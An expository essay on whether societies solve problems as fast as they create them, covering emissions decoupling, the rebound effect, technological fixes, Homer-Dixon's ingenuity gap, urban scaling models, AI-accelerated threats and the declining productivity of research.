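Decoupling is relative when harm rises more slowly than output, and absolute when harm falls while output rises. In the IPAT identity, absolute decoupling means that harm per unit of output falls faster than output grows.

The world as a whole has achieved relative decoupling, meaning that emissions have grown more slowly than GDP. Between 2005 and 2024, GDP grew 84% and carbon dioxide emissions 32%, according to Gresser (2025) in *The World is Growing More ‘Carbon-Efficient’*. Emissions per dollar of GDP therefore fell about 28%, or 1.7% a year. GDP grew 3.3% a year, so emissions per dollar would have had to fall 3.2% a year to keep total emissions level. The gap between the actual and required declines has since narrowed. The International Energy Agency (2026) estimates in *Global Energy Review 2026* that GDP grew 3.1% in 2025 and energy-related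 emissions only 0.4%, which implies that emissions per dollar fell 2.6%.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall 0.4% in 2026 to 38.2 billion tonnes, compared with about 9 billion in 1960. The estimate ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, as Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) notes, and much of the expected fall comes from an oil shock after conflict in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use bring the projected total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Total emissions grew 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

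Additional solar power, wind power and electric vehicles avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more emissions in 2026 than in 2025, offsetting about two-thirds of what rising demand would otherwise add, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). High oil prices helped cancel the remaining growth of roughly a quarter of a billion tonnes this year, but emissions can rise again when oil supply recovers.

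Some economies have achieved absolute decoupling, meaning they grew while their emissions fell. According to the EEA's *Key trends and drivers in GHG emissions in the EU*, the European Union's GDP rose by more than 70% between 1990 and 2024 while its net greenhouse-gas emissions fell 40%. Emissions per euro of GDP fell from 521 grams to 184. CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut fossil emissions while growing in 2016–2025, up from 22 in the previous decade, but those 40 produce only 26% of the world's total.

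Moving dirty industries abroad, as critics say rich countries have done, accounts for only part of the fall in Europe's emissions. The usual national figures do assign the emissions from imported steel to the country that made it, as Our World in Data's *Carbon intensity* (2026) explains, but figures adjusted for trade also show Europe's emissions falling, from a higher level. The slow pace is a more serious problem. The EU's 40% cut works out at 1.5% a year, and at that pace emissions take about 46 years to halve.

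Carbon dioxide also accumulates in the air, because land and oceans absorb only about half of what people emit. Its concentration is now 54% above the pre-industrial level. The world can emit about 150 billion tonnes more and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. That is less than four years of emissions at the present rate.

### The rebound effect

Efficiency often saves less than engineers expect, because it makes the harmful activity cheaper. Take a driver who covers 10,000 km a year in a car that burns 8 litres per 100 km, or 800 litres in all. A new car needs 6 litres per 100 km, so the expected use is 600 litres. But each kilometre now costs 25% less in fuel. If the driver responds by driving 5% more, the car burns 630 litres and saves 170 instead of 200. The rebound effect is the lost share of the saving:

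$$\text{rebound} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}} = 1 - \frac{170}{200} = 15\%$$

If the driver went 20% further, the car would burn 720 litres and the rebound would be 60%. If the driver went a third further, the saving would vanish, and beyond that the efficient car would burn more than the old one. The economist William Stanley Jevons thought this last outcome was normal. In 1865 he pointed out that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds since 1830, while their total coal use had risen tenfold. Railways and ships would have raised the demand for iron anyway, so his figures overstate the effect of efficiency.

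People drive more when fuel-efficient cars make driving cheaper, and most estimates for American drivers suggest this cancels between about 5% and 30% of the expected fuel saving. The effect across a whole economy is harder to measure because people also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make. Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that it may cancel more than half of the expected energy saving, though the models behind that figure depend heavily on their assumptions.

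The remedies for lead and CFCs largely avoided this problem. A catalytic converter makes a car more expensive, and the substitutes for CFCs cost more at first, so neither gave people a reason to use more of the harmful product. Governments can also remove the incentive to use more with a tax. In the example, a tax that raised the fuel price by a third would return the cost per kilometre to its original level, and the full 200 litres would still be saved.

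### Solutions that create problems

In *Technopessimism Is Bunk*, the economic historian Mokyr (2013) argues that when technology solves one problem, it usually creates another that people then have to solve. He compares this to running to stay in place. In his example, coal-burning steam engines replaced less powerful water mills, windmills and horses, but burning coal gave London its smog. Scientists later found that coal, oil and gas were also warming the planet. Mokyr hopes that cheap renewable energy will be the next step.

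The history of refrigerants fits his account closely. CFCs replaced poisonous gases but damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone. But Wang (2026) reports in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* that some HFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs too. Argus Media, citing the EU's emissions database, reports that fluorinated gases, most of them HFCs, made up 3.3% of greenhouse-gas emissions in 2025.

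Mokyr is an optimist, but his argument leaves open whether each new problem is smaller than the one before. It was smaller when HFCs replaced CFCs as refrigerants, because CFCs are also potent greenhouse gases and the switch reduced warming as well as protecting the ozone layer. With coal, the later problem is larger. Smog killed people in particular cities and cleared when households there stopped burning coal, whereas carbon dioxide affects every country and stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

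Using antibiotics promotes resistance to them. In any large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation or an acquired gene that lets them survive a drug. The drug kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply and can pass the gene to other species. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this in 1945, and within a few years resistant bacteria were common in hospitals. Resistance is an externality, like smoke, because each patient gets the full benefit of a dose but bears almost none of the harm from making the drug less effective for everyone else.

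A new antibiotic works until bacteria adapt to it, but firms have little financial reason to make one. Doctors sensibly keep a new drug in reserve, so it hardly sells. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt the next year. An international research project estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and forecast 1.91 million a year by 2050. Even so, antibiotics have saved far more lives than resistance has taken. The danger is that existing drugs stop working faster than chemists can replace them.

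### When technological fixes work

In the 1960s, Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, made the best-known case for relying on technology. He argued that solving a social problem directly requires changing how millions of people behave, which is slow and often fails. Engineers can sometimes make that change unnecessary, for example by building a desalination plant so that a city short of water doesn't have to persuade everyone to use less. Weinberg accepted that such fixes seldom reach the root of a problem. He wanted them, according to Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?*, because they relieve the most urgent suffering while people work out a more complete solution.

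Alvin Weinberg's favourite examples weaken his case for technological fixes. He thought the hydrogen bomb had gone a long way towards solving the problem of war, because it made attack suicidal without any change in human nature. But that peace depends on leaders staying rational and warning systems never failing badly. The philosopher Arne Naess had a different objection to technological fixes. He argued that they depend on defining a problem narrowly enough for engineers to solve, which protects the way of life that caused it.

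Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson asked when fixes work, in a *Nature* article of December 2008 that ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes. They compared vaccination, which has improved for two centuries, with the teaching of reading, where no method has won lasting acceptance. From this they drew three rules:

1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine protects a child even in a badly run health system, while a reading scheme depends on the teacher.
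2. People must be able to judge the results by standards that few of them dispute.
3. Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Smallpox meets all three rules. One successful vaccination protected a person for years, and the virus had no animal host. The rash was so distinctive that villagers could identify a case from a photograph, which made success easy to check. Freeze-drying and the forked needle improved a vaccine that had worked since 1796. But the vaccine met the rules for some 170 years before the campaign that eradicated the disease. The rules explain why eradication was possible but not when it happened, which depended on money and organisation.

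Carbon dioxide emissions fit these rules only in part. A solar panel cuts emissions if someone burns less coal as a result, and that depends on power grids, prices and demand. Tonnes of carbon dioxide are easy to count, but the benefit of cutting them is hard to notice. *Why Carbon Capture is Not Enough*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that a household with sewage piling up will act at once. Nobody can see or smell carbon dioxide. The third rule fits better, because solar cells and wind turbines give engineers a standard design to refine, and their costs have fallen steeply.

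Sarewitz and Nelson thought that machines for taking carbon dioxide directly from the air satisfied their rules better than an overhaul of the energy system did. Eighteen years later, new methods of carbon removal offset less than thirty minutes' worth of the world's fossil emissions a year, according to the Global Carbon Project. Solar and wind power installed since 2019 avoided about 2.6 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025, by the IEA's estimate, or roughly a thousand times as much. Solar and wind produce electricity that people will pay for, while captured carbon has few buyers unless a government creates them. The rules don't account for that difference. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using them more modestly, to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing policies.

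The commercial advantage of clean power also supports putting technology ahead of treaties. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the reasoning that if clean energy costs less than fossil fuel, every country will want it and there is no burden to share. But governments did much to make solar power cheap. German subsidies created much of the early demand, and Chinese support helped build the factories. The economist Wagner (2023) concludes that anyone who trusts in clean technology should want the state to speed up its use.

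### What drops out of the record

Survivors write the histories of whether people solve their problems in time. If 100 isolated societies each ran a 10% risk of collapse every century, about 59 would remain after five centuries, and historians in each could truthfully report that their society had overcome all its crises. If they estimated the risk from their own past alone, they would put it at zero. Archaeologists can correct for this by studying the remains of societies that collapsed, but no one would be left to count a disaster that killed everyone.

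This bias affects only harms large enough to wipe out the people who keep the records. Humanity's survival so far is therefore poor evidence about dangers that could end it. Leaded petrol was not a danger of that size, so the bias does not distort its history, and the fall of lead is good evidence about similar pollutants.

Lists of technology's failures also omit harms that nobody measured, which makes the record look better than it was. Clair Patterson discovered lead pollution by accident, when lead kept contaminating the samples he was using to date the Earth.

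Memory distorts the record in the opposite direction. People stop talking about problems once they are solved, so most of the problems they can name are unsolved, and technology seems less effective than it is. Forgetting can also undo a solution, since parents who have never seen measles may fear the vaccine more than the disease. Ozone protection nearly lapsed in a similar way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted, but scientists had detected the rise only because a few monitoring stations were still measuring a gas that most people assumed was gone.

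## When problems grow faster than the capacity to solve them

Monitoring a banned gas is one of many tasks that accumulate as societies take on more problems. In the 1990s the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon asked whether the need for solutions could grow faster than a society's ability to supply them. He called the shortfall an ingenuity gap.

### The ingenuity gap

Homer-Dixon (1995), in *The Ingenuity Gap*, defines ingenuity as ideas applied to practical problems. A society's requirement for ingenuity is the smallest amount that would keep it as satisfied as it was before a resource ran short. The supply is the amount people actually deliver, which involves both thinking of solutions and putting them into practice.

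Homer-Dixon expects the requirement for ingenuity to rise as people use more of each resource relative to what is available, and to rise fastest for living resources. When an iron mine runs out, people need another source of iron, but when they lose a forest, they lose the timber, soil washes off the hillsides, and silt fills the reservoirs, so they need several solutions at once. The damage may stay small for years and then increase suddenly. People respond by managing land and water more tightly, which leaves less slack when something fails.

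Plant breeders use technical ingenuity to produce a wheat that survives drought. Arranging to pay them and get the seed to farmers takes social ingenuity. Homer-Dixon thinks the social kind usually has to come first, and the Green Revolution supports this view, since foundations and governments had to organise research that the market would not fund. Sometimes social ingenuity alone is enough, as when a government arranges emergency credit and food transfers before a harvest fails.

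Several things limit the supply of solutions. Nobody owns the open sea, so fish prices don't reflect how close a fishery is to collapse. Poor countries lack money and trained people. In 1980, sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, compared with 2,900 in developed countries. Scientific progress can't always be sped up, because discoveries build on earlier ones and some natural systems are too complicated for anyone to understand.

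Simon and Boserup expected scarcity to prompt solutions. Homer-Dixon agrees that it often does, but the most original part of his theory is the political argument that scarcity can also damage the institutions that produce them. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that small groups organise faster than large ones and mostly try to enlarge their own share of wealth. When water runs short, a few big landowners can unite to protect their wells long before thousands of smallholders unite to ration them. Scarcity also makes control of the resource more valuable, which increases the incentive to capture the state. It diverts money to emergencies too, so a government facing soil erosion tends to buy fertiliser before it funds research on hardier crops. Scarcity can therefore reduce the supply of solutions while increasing the need for them.

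One reply is that conflict over scarce resources can remove the groups that block reform. Homer-Dixon accepts this if one of the challengers wins and can build new institutions. If the fighting drags on, it destroys knowledge and capital.

### What would count against the theory

Ingenuity has no agreed unit, and Homer-Dixon admits he has no precise measures of it. Counting ideas would not help much, because by his definition an elaborate plan that fails contains more ingenuity than a simple one that works. The argument becomes circular if an observer infers an ingenuity gap from a country's failure and then uses the gap to explain that failure, because no country could then be a counterexample.

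He comes closest to a testable prediction when he says that a large gap means the harm from scarcity will probably last. Researchers could rate countries in advance on how scarce their resources are, how far narrow interests control the state and how much capital they have. If the badly rated countries later reduced the harm about as often as the others, that would be evidence against the theory.

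Homer-Dixon uses his cases as illustrations and did not choose them by any such rule. In the Philippines, he writes, poverty strengthens loyalty to one's own group at the expense of the nation, and in Russia turmoil crippled science. But in Java, villagers shared the burden of scarce cropland, a difference he attributes to culture. He may be right, but unless someone measures the culture beforehand, the theory can fit either outcome.

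India's later history supports Homer-Dixon's argument in some ways and contradicts it in others. He cited a 1987 study that attributed India's slow growth to interest groups and weak parties. But the government had begun sweeping reforms during a currency crisis in 1991, and income per person has more than tripled since 1995 while the population has grown by about half. A state full of narrow coalitions did supply a good deal of social ingenuity. In Punjab, though, the water table keeps falling, partly because farmers' organisations defend the free electricity that runs their pumps, which is almost exactly the mechanism he described.

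His forecasts have had mixed results too. In *Ingenuity Theory*, a lecture to the Royal Society from the early 2000s, he said that very poor societies, especially in Africa, were "losing the race decisively". Since 2000 the death rate among children under five in sub-Saharan Africa has fallen by more than half, and life expectancy has risen by about ten years. The number of undernourished Africans has also risen, to about 300 million, but "decisively" was wrong. He also thought violent groups would almost certainly have crude biological, chemical or nuclear weapons within a decade or two. This was not a bold forecast, because a Japanese cult had already released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Islamic State did use mustard gas in 2015, but the nuclear attack he feared most has not happened.

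Homer-Dixon conceded in a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2000) that crowded cities and faster communication increase the supply of ingenuity as well as the need for it. Growing complexity therefore doesn't establish that need is outpacing supply. Establishing that would require comparing how fast each is growing, and nobody has measured either rate.

### Tainter on complexity and Ogburn on delay

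Homer-Dixon worried that solutions would stop coming, while the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter worried that they would cost too much. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) he argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. They adopt the most effective measures first, so each addition tends to achieve less. Suppose each new department costs 10 units a year, and the first four bring yearly benefits of 50, 25, 12 and 6. Together they still bring 93 units of benefit for 40 of cost, but the fourth costs more than it brings in. A society that keeps adding departments like the fourth uses up its reserves, and its members have less and less reason to support it. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid loss of complexity, and he thinks it can leave some survivors better off because they no longer pay for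 the state.

Tainter's main case is the western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself at first, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC Rome stopped levying its direct tax on citizens in Italy. Once expansion slowed, emperors had to pay for the army out of each year's harvest. In emergencies they put less silver in the coinage, which went from nearly pure under Augustus to less than 5% silver by about 270. Diocletian and his successors then restored order with a bigger army, more officials and heavier taxes. In Tainter's account, this exhausted the farmers who paid for it, and the West fell apart in the fifth century.

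The eastern half of the empire is a problem for Tainter's argument, because it had much the same army, laws and tax system and lasted until 1453. Tainter's defenders answer, correctly, that the East was richer and easier to defend, but then wealth and geography explain much of what complexity was supposed to explain. Archaeologists have also found prosperous fourth-century farmland in north Africa, which doesn't look like a countryside worn out by taxes. The West lost the region's tax revenue when the Vandals took Carthage in 439. Tainter's argument shares a weakness with Homer-Dixon's, since nobody can measure the return on an extra unit of complexity.

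In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a new technology and the laws and customs that suit it. His best example was industrial accidents. Machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but most states didn't pass laws to compensate them until the 1910s, about forty years later.

The same delay does more damage when the problem grows faster. Over forty years, a harm growing 3% a year slightly more than triples, while one growing 10% a year becomes 45 times as large. If technology speeds up and legislatures don't, fast-growing harms like the second become more common.

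But the length of the lag depends on more than the technology. Germany introduced accident insurance for workers in 1884 and Britain passed a compensation law in 1897, so politics must account for much of the American delay. Dating the start of a lag also requires judging when the law should have changed, which is easier in hindsight. Ogburn later accepted that the first change need not be technological.

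### Cities that have to innovate faster and faster

A model of urban growth turns the race into an equation. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes in the United States, China and Europe. They found that many quantities follow

$$Y = Y_0 N^{\beta}$$

where Y is the city's total of something, such as wages, N is its population and Y₀ is a constant. If β is one, a city with twice the people has twice the total. If β is above one, it has more than twice. The last column below follows from their exponents.

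| Quantity | Cities and year | β | Amount per person in a city ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331 in the US, 2001 | 1.27 | 86% more |
| New AIDS cases | 93 in the US, 2002–03 | 1.23 | 70% more |
| Serious crimes | 287 in the US, 2003 | 1.16 | 45% more |
| Total wages | 361 in the US, 2002 | 1.12 | 32% more |
| Housing | 316 in the US, 1990 | 1.00 | The same |
| Road surface | 29 in Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 32% less |
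| Petrol stations | 318 in the US, 2001 | 0.77 | 41% less |

Infrastructure costs less per person in larger cities, while activities that depend on people meeting, such as invention and the spread of infection, increase per person. Walking speed also rises with city population, with an exponent of 0.09. Patents rise more steeply than crimes, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests solutions may outpace problems, although few patents have anything to do with crime.

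To get from these comparisons to growth, Bettencourt and colleagues suppose that a city spends its output on upkeep, which costs R per person per year, and on adding new people, at a cost of E each. The population then changes by

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}N$$

With β below one, upkeep eventually absorbs all the output and the city stops growing. With β equal to one, growth is exponential. With β above one, a city whose output exceeds its upkeep grows faster than exponentially, and the formula reaches an infinite population at a finite date, a finite-time singularity. While upkeep takes only a small share of output, the time left until that date is roughly

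$$t_c \approx \frac{E}{(\beta-1)\,Y_0}\cdot\frac{1}{N^{\beta-1}}$$

Resources run out before any city gets there, and the model then predicts stagnation and collapse. A city avoids this only if a major innovation changes Y₀, R or E and starts a new cycle. But the new cycle begins with a larger population, so it is shorter.

If β is 1.15 and everything else is equal, the approximate formula gives a city ten times larger 10 to the power −0.15, or 0.71, of the time before its next reset, which is 29% less. If the smaller city has 50 years, the larger one has about 35, and a city a hundred times larger has 25. The full formula gives a bigger reduction when upkeep takes a large share of output. If it takes half of the smaller city's output, the city ten times larger has 37% less time. The acceleration is still gradual, since under the approximate formula the population has to grow a hundredfold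 to halve the interval.

Bettencourt and colleagues estimate the interval for a city of a million people at about 50 years. They take E/R to be about twenty years, the time a person needs to become productive. They also in effect set Y₀ equal to R, and doubling Y₀ would roughly halve the estimate. Their historical evidence comes from one city, New York, which is weak support for a general law. Its population grew in accelerating spurts with brief slowdowns in between, and the spurts got shorter as the city grew, in line with an exponent of 1.09.

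The prediction of an infinite population also depends on the exact formula. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) accept in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* that other curves, such as output proportional to N log N, can fit the data about as well as a power law. With N log N, growth still accelerates but the population stays finite at every date, so there is no deadline.

A more serious problem is that the exponents come from comparing different cities in one year, while the growth equation describes one city over time. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) tracked wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The exponent held steady at about 1.13 across cities, but within individual cities it averaged between 4 and 5 and varied widely. The higher exponents don't mean the singularity is closer, because population growth may have caused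 little of the rise in wages. If a city's population grows 1% a year while inflation and national growth push its total wages up 5% a year, the measured exponent is 5.

Marquis and Barthelemy also show that comparing cities can produce a curve that no single city follows. In 19 cities they examined, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population, sometimes with a change of slope, yet comparing the cities with one another gave an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 because their densities differed. *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (2019) partly defends such comparisons. With no outside forces and enough fast-growing cities, the average exponent within cities should approach the one across them, but real cities are subject to many outside forces.

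The growth equation also converts every surplus into more people, but in rich countries families have become smaller as incomes have risen, and people spend much of the surplus on living better. The comparison between cities is solid evidence that large ones produce more patents and more crime per person, but weak evidence that they must innovate at ever shorter intervals or collapse.

### When AI speeds up threats more than defences

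In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months. Society would have less time to adapt, and the lack of time would be most serious where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it.

Their example is viruses and vaccines. AI could help to design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Suppose a new threat takes ten months to design and two to produce, while the defence takes ten months to design and fourteen to test, manufacture and deliver. If AI makes design ten times faster, the threat takes three months instead of twelve, and the defence takes fifteen instead of twenty-four. The defence still takes twelve months longer, but an attacker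 who could once have produced two threats in the time it took to answer one can now produce five.

The Covid-19 pandemic supports the claim about vaccines. In January 2020 the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, so faster design would have saved almost no time. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine. The claim about viruses is less certain, because an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and working experiments, and AI can't supply all of those.

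Chan and colleagues think attack and defence in cyber security could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other, but that human procedures could still slow the defenders. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, for example, spread through computers whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier. AI can write patches sooner, but a hospital still has to check that a patch won't disable its scanners.

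Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch may be mild. AI systems could surpass people in a few fields long before they do in general, which would give society more warning. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow dangerous technologies as well as useful ones, and AI could speed up work on safety. The order of events also matters, since models that can help make a biological weapon might arrive before developers have safeguards against misuse.

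Because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans now, fund medical countermeasures and use AI in their own policy work to decide faster. Some defences against biological threats can be in place before the threat exists. For example, stocks of good masks and better ventilation protect people against airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet.

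## Why each new advance takes more research

Homer-Dixon had no unit for ingenuity, but economists have measured something similar, the amount of research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. They start from the fact that using an idea does not use it up. A carmaker that opens a second factory must buy machines and hire workers, but it can reuse its existing designs for free. In 1990 the American economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference, and the theory later won him a Nobel prize. In his model, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate for ever, and doubling their number doubles the rate.

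Five years later Charles Jones, another American economist, pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in US research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, yet income per person was growing no faster. He therefore changed Romer's model so that research could become harder as knowledge accumulates.

### Jones's idea production function

Let A be the level of technology, which could be TFP for a whole economy or the number of transistors on a chip, and let S be the number of researchers. The idea production function gives the amount by which A rises each year:

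$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha\,S^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The constant α only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ is 0.75, for instance because rival laboratories race to make the same discovery.

The exponent β measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, such as computers and gene sequencers, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries and more to learn before making the next one. If β is zero, the yearly gain per researcher rises in proportion to A, which is Romer's case. If β is one, these effects cancel out, and each researcher adds the same absolute amount every year. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* illustrates this with cooks who invent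 one recipe a year. Their stock of recipes grows linearly, so its percentage growth falls even though the cooks are just as inventive. If β is above one, even the absolute gain per researcher shrinks as A grows.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g:

$$g = \alpha\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

As A rises, the last factor pulls growth down. Growth stays constant only if $S^{\lambda}$ rises exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$. If the number of researchers grows at a rate $g_S$, the first grows at $\lambda g_S$ and the second at $\beta g$. Setting the two equal gives the steady growth rate:

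$$g = \frac{\lambda\, g_S}{\beta}$$

With λ at one and β at three, the number of researchers has to grow 3% a year to keep technology growing 1% a year. Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers once, and the number then grows 3% a year as before. Technology grows 2% a year at first, but its growth gradually returns to 1%. The level of technology ends up about 26% higher than it would have been. In Romer's model, the same policy would have doubled the growth rate permanently.

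### If the number of researchers stopped growing

Suppose technology is growing 1% a year, β is three, and from then on the number of researchers stays fixed. Under Jones's equation, $A^{\beta}$ then rises by the same amount every year. If A starts at 1 and $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start,

$$A(t) = (1+\beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}$$

After 100 years, the expression 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 100 equals 4, so growth has fallen to a quarter of its original rate, or 0.25% a year, and technology has risen by a factor of the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Steady growth of 1% would have raised it 2.7-fold but, if λ is one, would have required twenty times as many researchers by the end of the century.

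| Years after the freeze | Growth per year | Level of technology | Level at a steady 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 20 |

This is a plateau in which technology keeps improving but takes about 233 years to double instead of 70. Growth slows gradually, falling only from 1% to about 0.8% in the first decade of the freeze, so people at the time could easily mistake the decline for a temporary slump.

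### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

Jones's 1995 evidence covered whole economies, so it didn't rule out the possibility that the added researchers were working on new products, while research on each existing product was as productive as ever. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests this by looking at individual technologies. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If a crop's yield grows 2% a year with 100 researchers, and later takes 200 researchers to grow 2% a year, research productivity has halved.

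The number of "effective" researchers is calculated by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the earnings of highly educated workers. If those workers earn $100,000 each, a $100 million budget counts as 1,000 researchers, even if much of the money was spent on equipment.

The clearest result was for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives the results for each field. The ranges in the table come from different ways of counting research effort.

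| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β, if λ is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
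| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | Not comparable |

Research productivity in chips has fallen steeply, even though chips have the smallest β of any field except cotton on its more favourable count. Each doubling of the transistor count cuts research productivity by only about 13%, but the count has doubled more than twenty times. In the whole economy, a single doubling of TFP cuts research productivity by about 90%. Even with a low β, growth in the transistor count would have slowed greatly if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, because the speed of the slowdown depends on β times the initial growth rate, which was about 35% a year. Growth would have fallen to about 9% a year by 2014, and the count would have risen about a thousandfold instead of more than a millionfold.

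To measure research productivity in medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved as death rates fell with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. For each cancer-related clinical trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. The result also depends heavily on how research is measured. When all publications are counted instead of trials, the productivity of cancer research fell by a factor of only 1.2 in thirty-one years.

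Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort in the US economy rose 23-fold, while research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 41. Nearly all of that fall comes from the rise in research effort, since TFP growth fell by less than half. At this pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. If new fields had fully made up for exhausted ones, as electricity did for steam, the 23-fold rise in research would have made the economy grow much faster.

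These estimates assume that λ is one. When Bloom and colleagues set it at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, their estimate of the fall in research productivity across the whole economy drops from 5.3% to 4.1% a year. That implies a β of about 2.6, but the ratio of λ to β, which determines steady growth, barely changes.

They also examined publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a stand-in for ideas. Research productivity fell at most of them, by about 9% a year on average. This is weaker evidence, because a successful young company's sales growth usually slows as it matures, even if its research stays as productive as before. What's New Under the Sun reports similar declines among companies in Germany and China, and in machine learning, where the number of authors grew about tenfold without speeding up progress. Results were mixed in Japanese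 manufacturing, and research productivity rose in Germany's information services.

### The dispute over what counts as an idea

Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues had to choose one. For chips, they assumed that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, and found that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with the same data, productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors.

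Guzey and colleagues also object that the unit used to measure progress changes between fields. Life expectancy has risen by a roughly fixed number of years per decade, so Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead of percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues argue that if economists always choose a unit that makes past progress look steady, measured productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast the field advances.

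Bloom and colleagues said in a September 2021 response, printed with the essay, that their claim concerns exponential growth, which underlies rising living standards. If a technology improves by only a fixed amount each year despite a growing research effort, exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. This answers the objection to their model but not the one to their title, because an engineer who adds far more transistors in a year than a predecessor did has not, in ordinary English, found ideas harder to come by.

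The choice of unit can reverse the result for chips because their β is below one, but it matters much less elsewhere. Crop yields rose by roughly the same absolute amount each year while research on maize and soybeans grew at least sixfold, so each researcher achieved less on either measure. The same holds for the whole economy, where TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s while its percentage growth slowed by less than half, so the absolute yearly gain less than doubled. Research grew 23-fold, so the absolute gain per effective researcher fell more than tenfold.

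TFP may not measure ideas at all. Guzey and colleagues point out that US TFP fell about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. TFP also misses most of the benefit of free services. Wikipedia, for example, adds hardly anything to measured output, although it replaced printed encyclopedias whose sales were counted.

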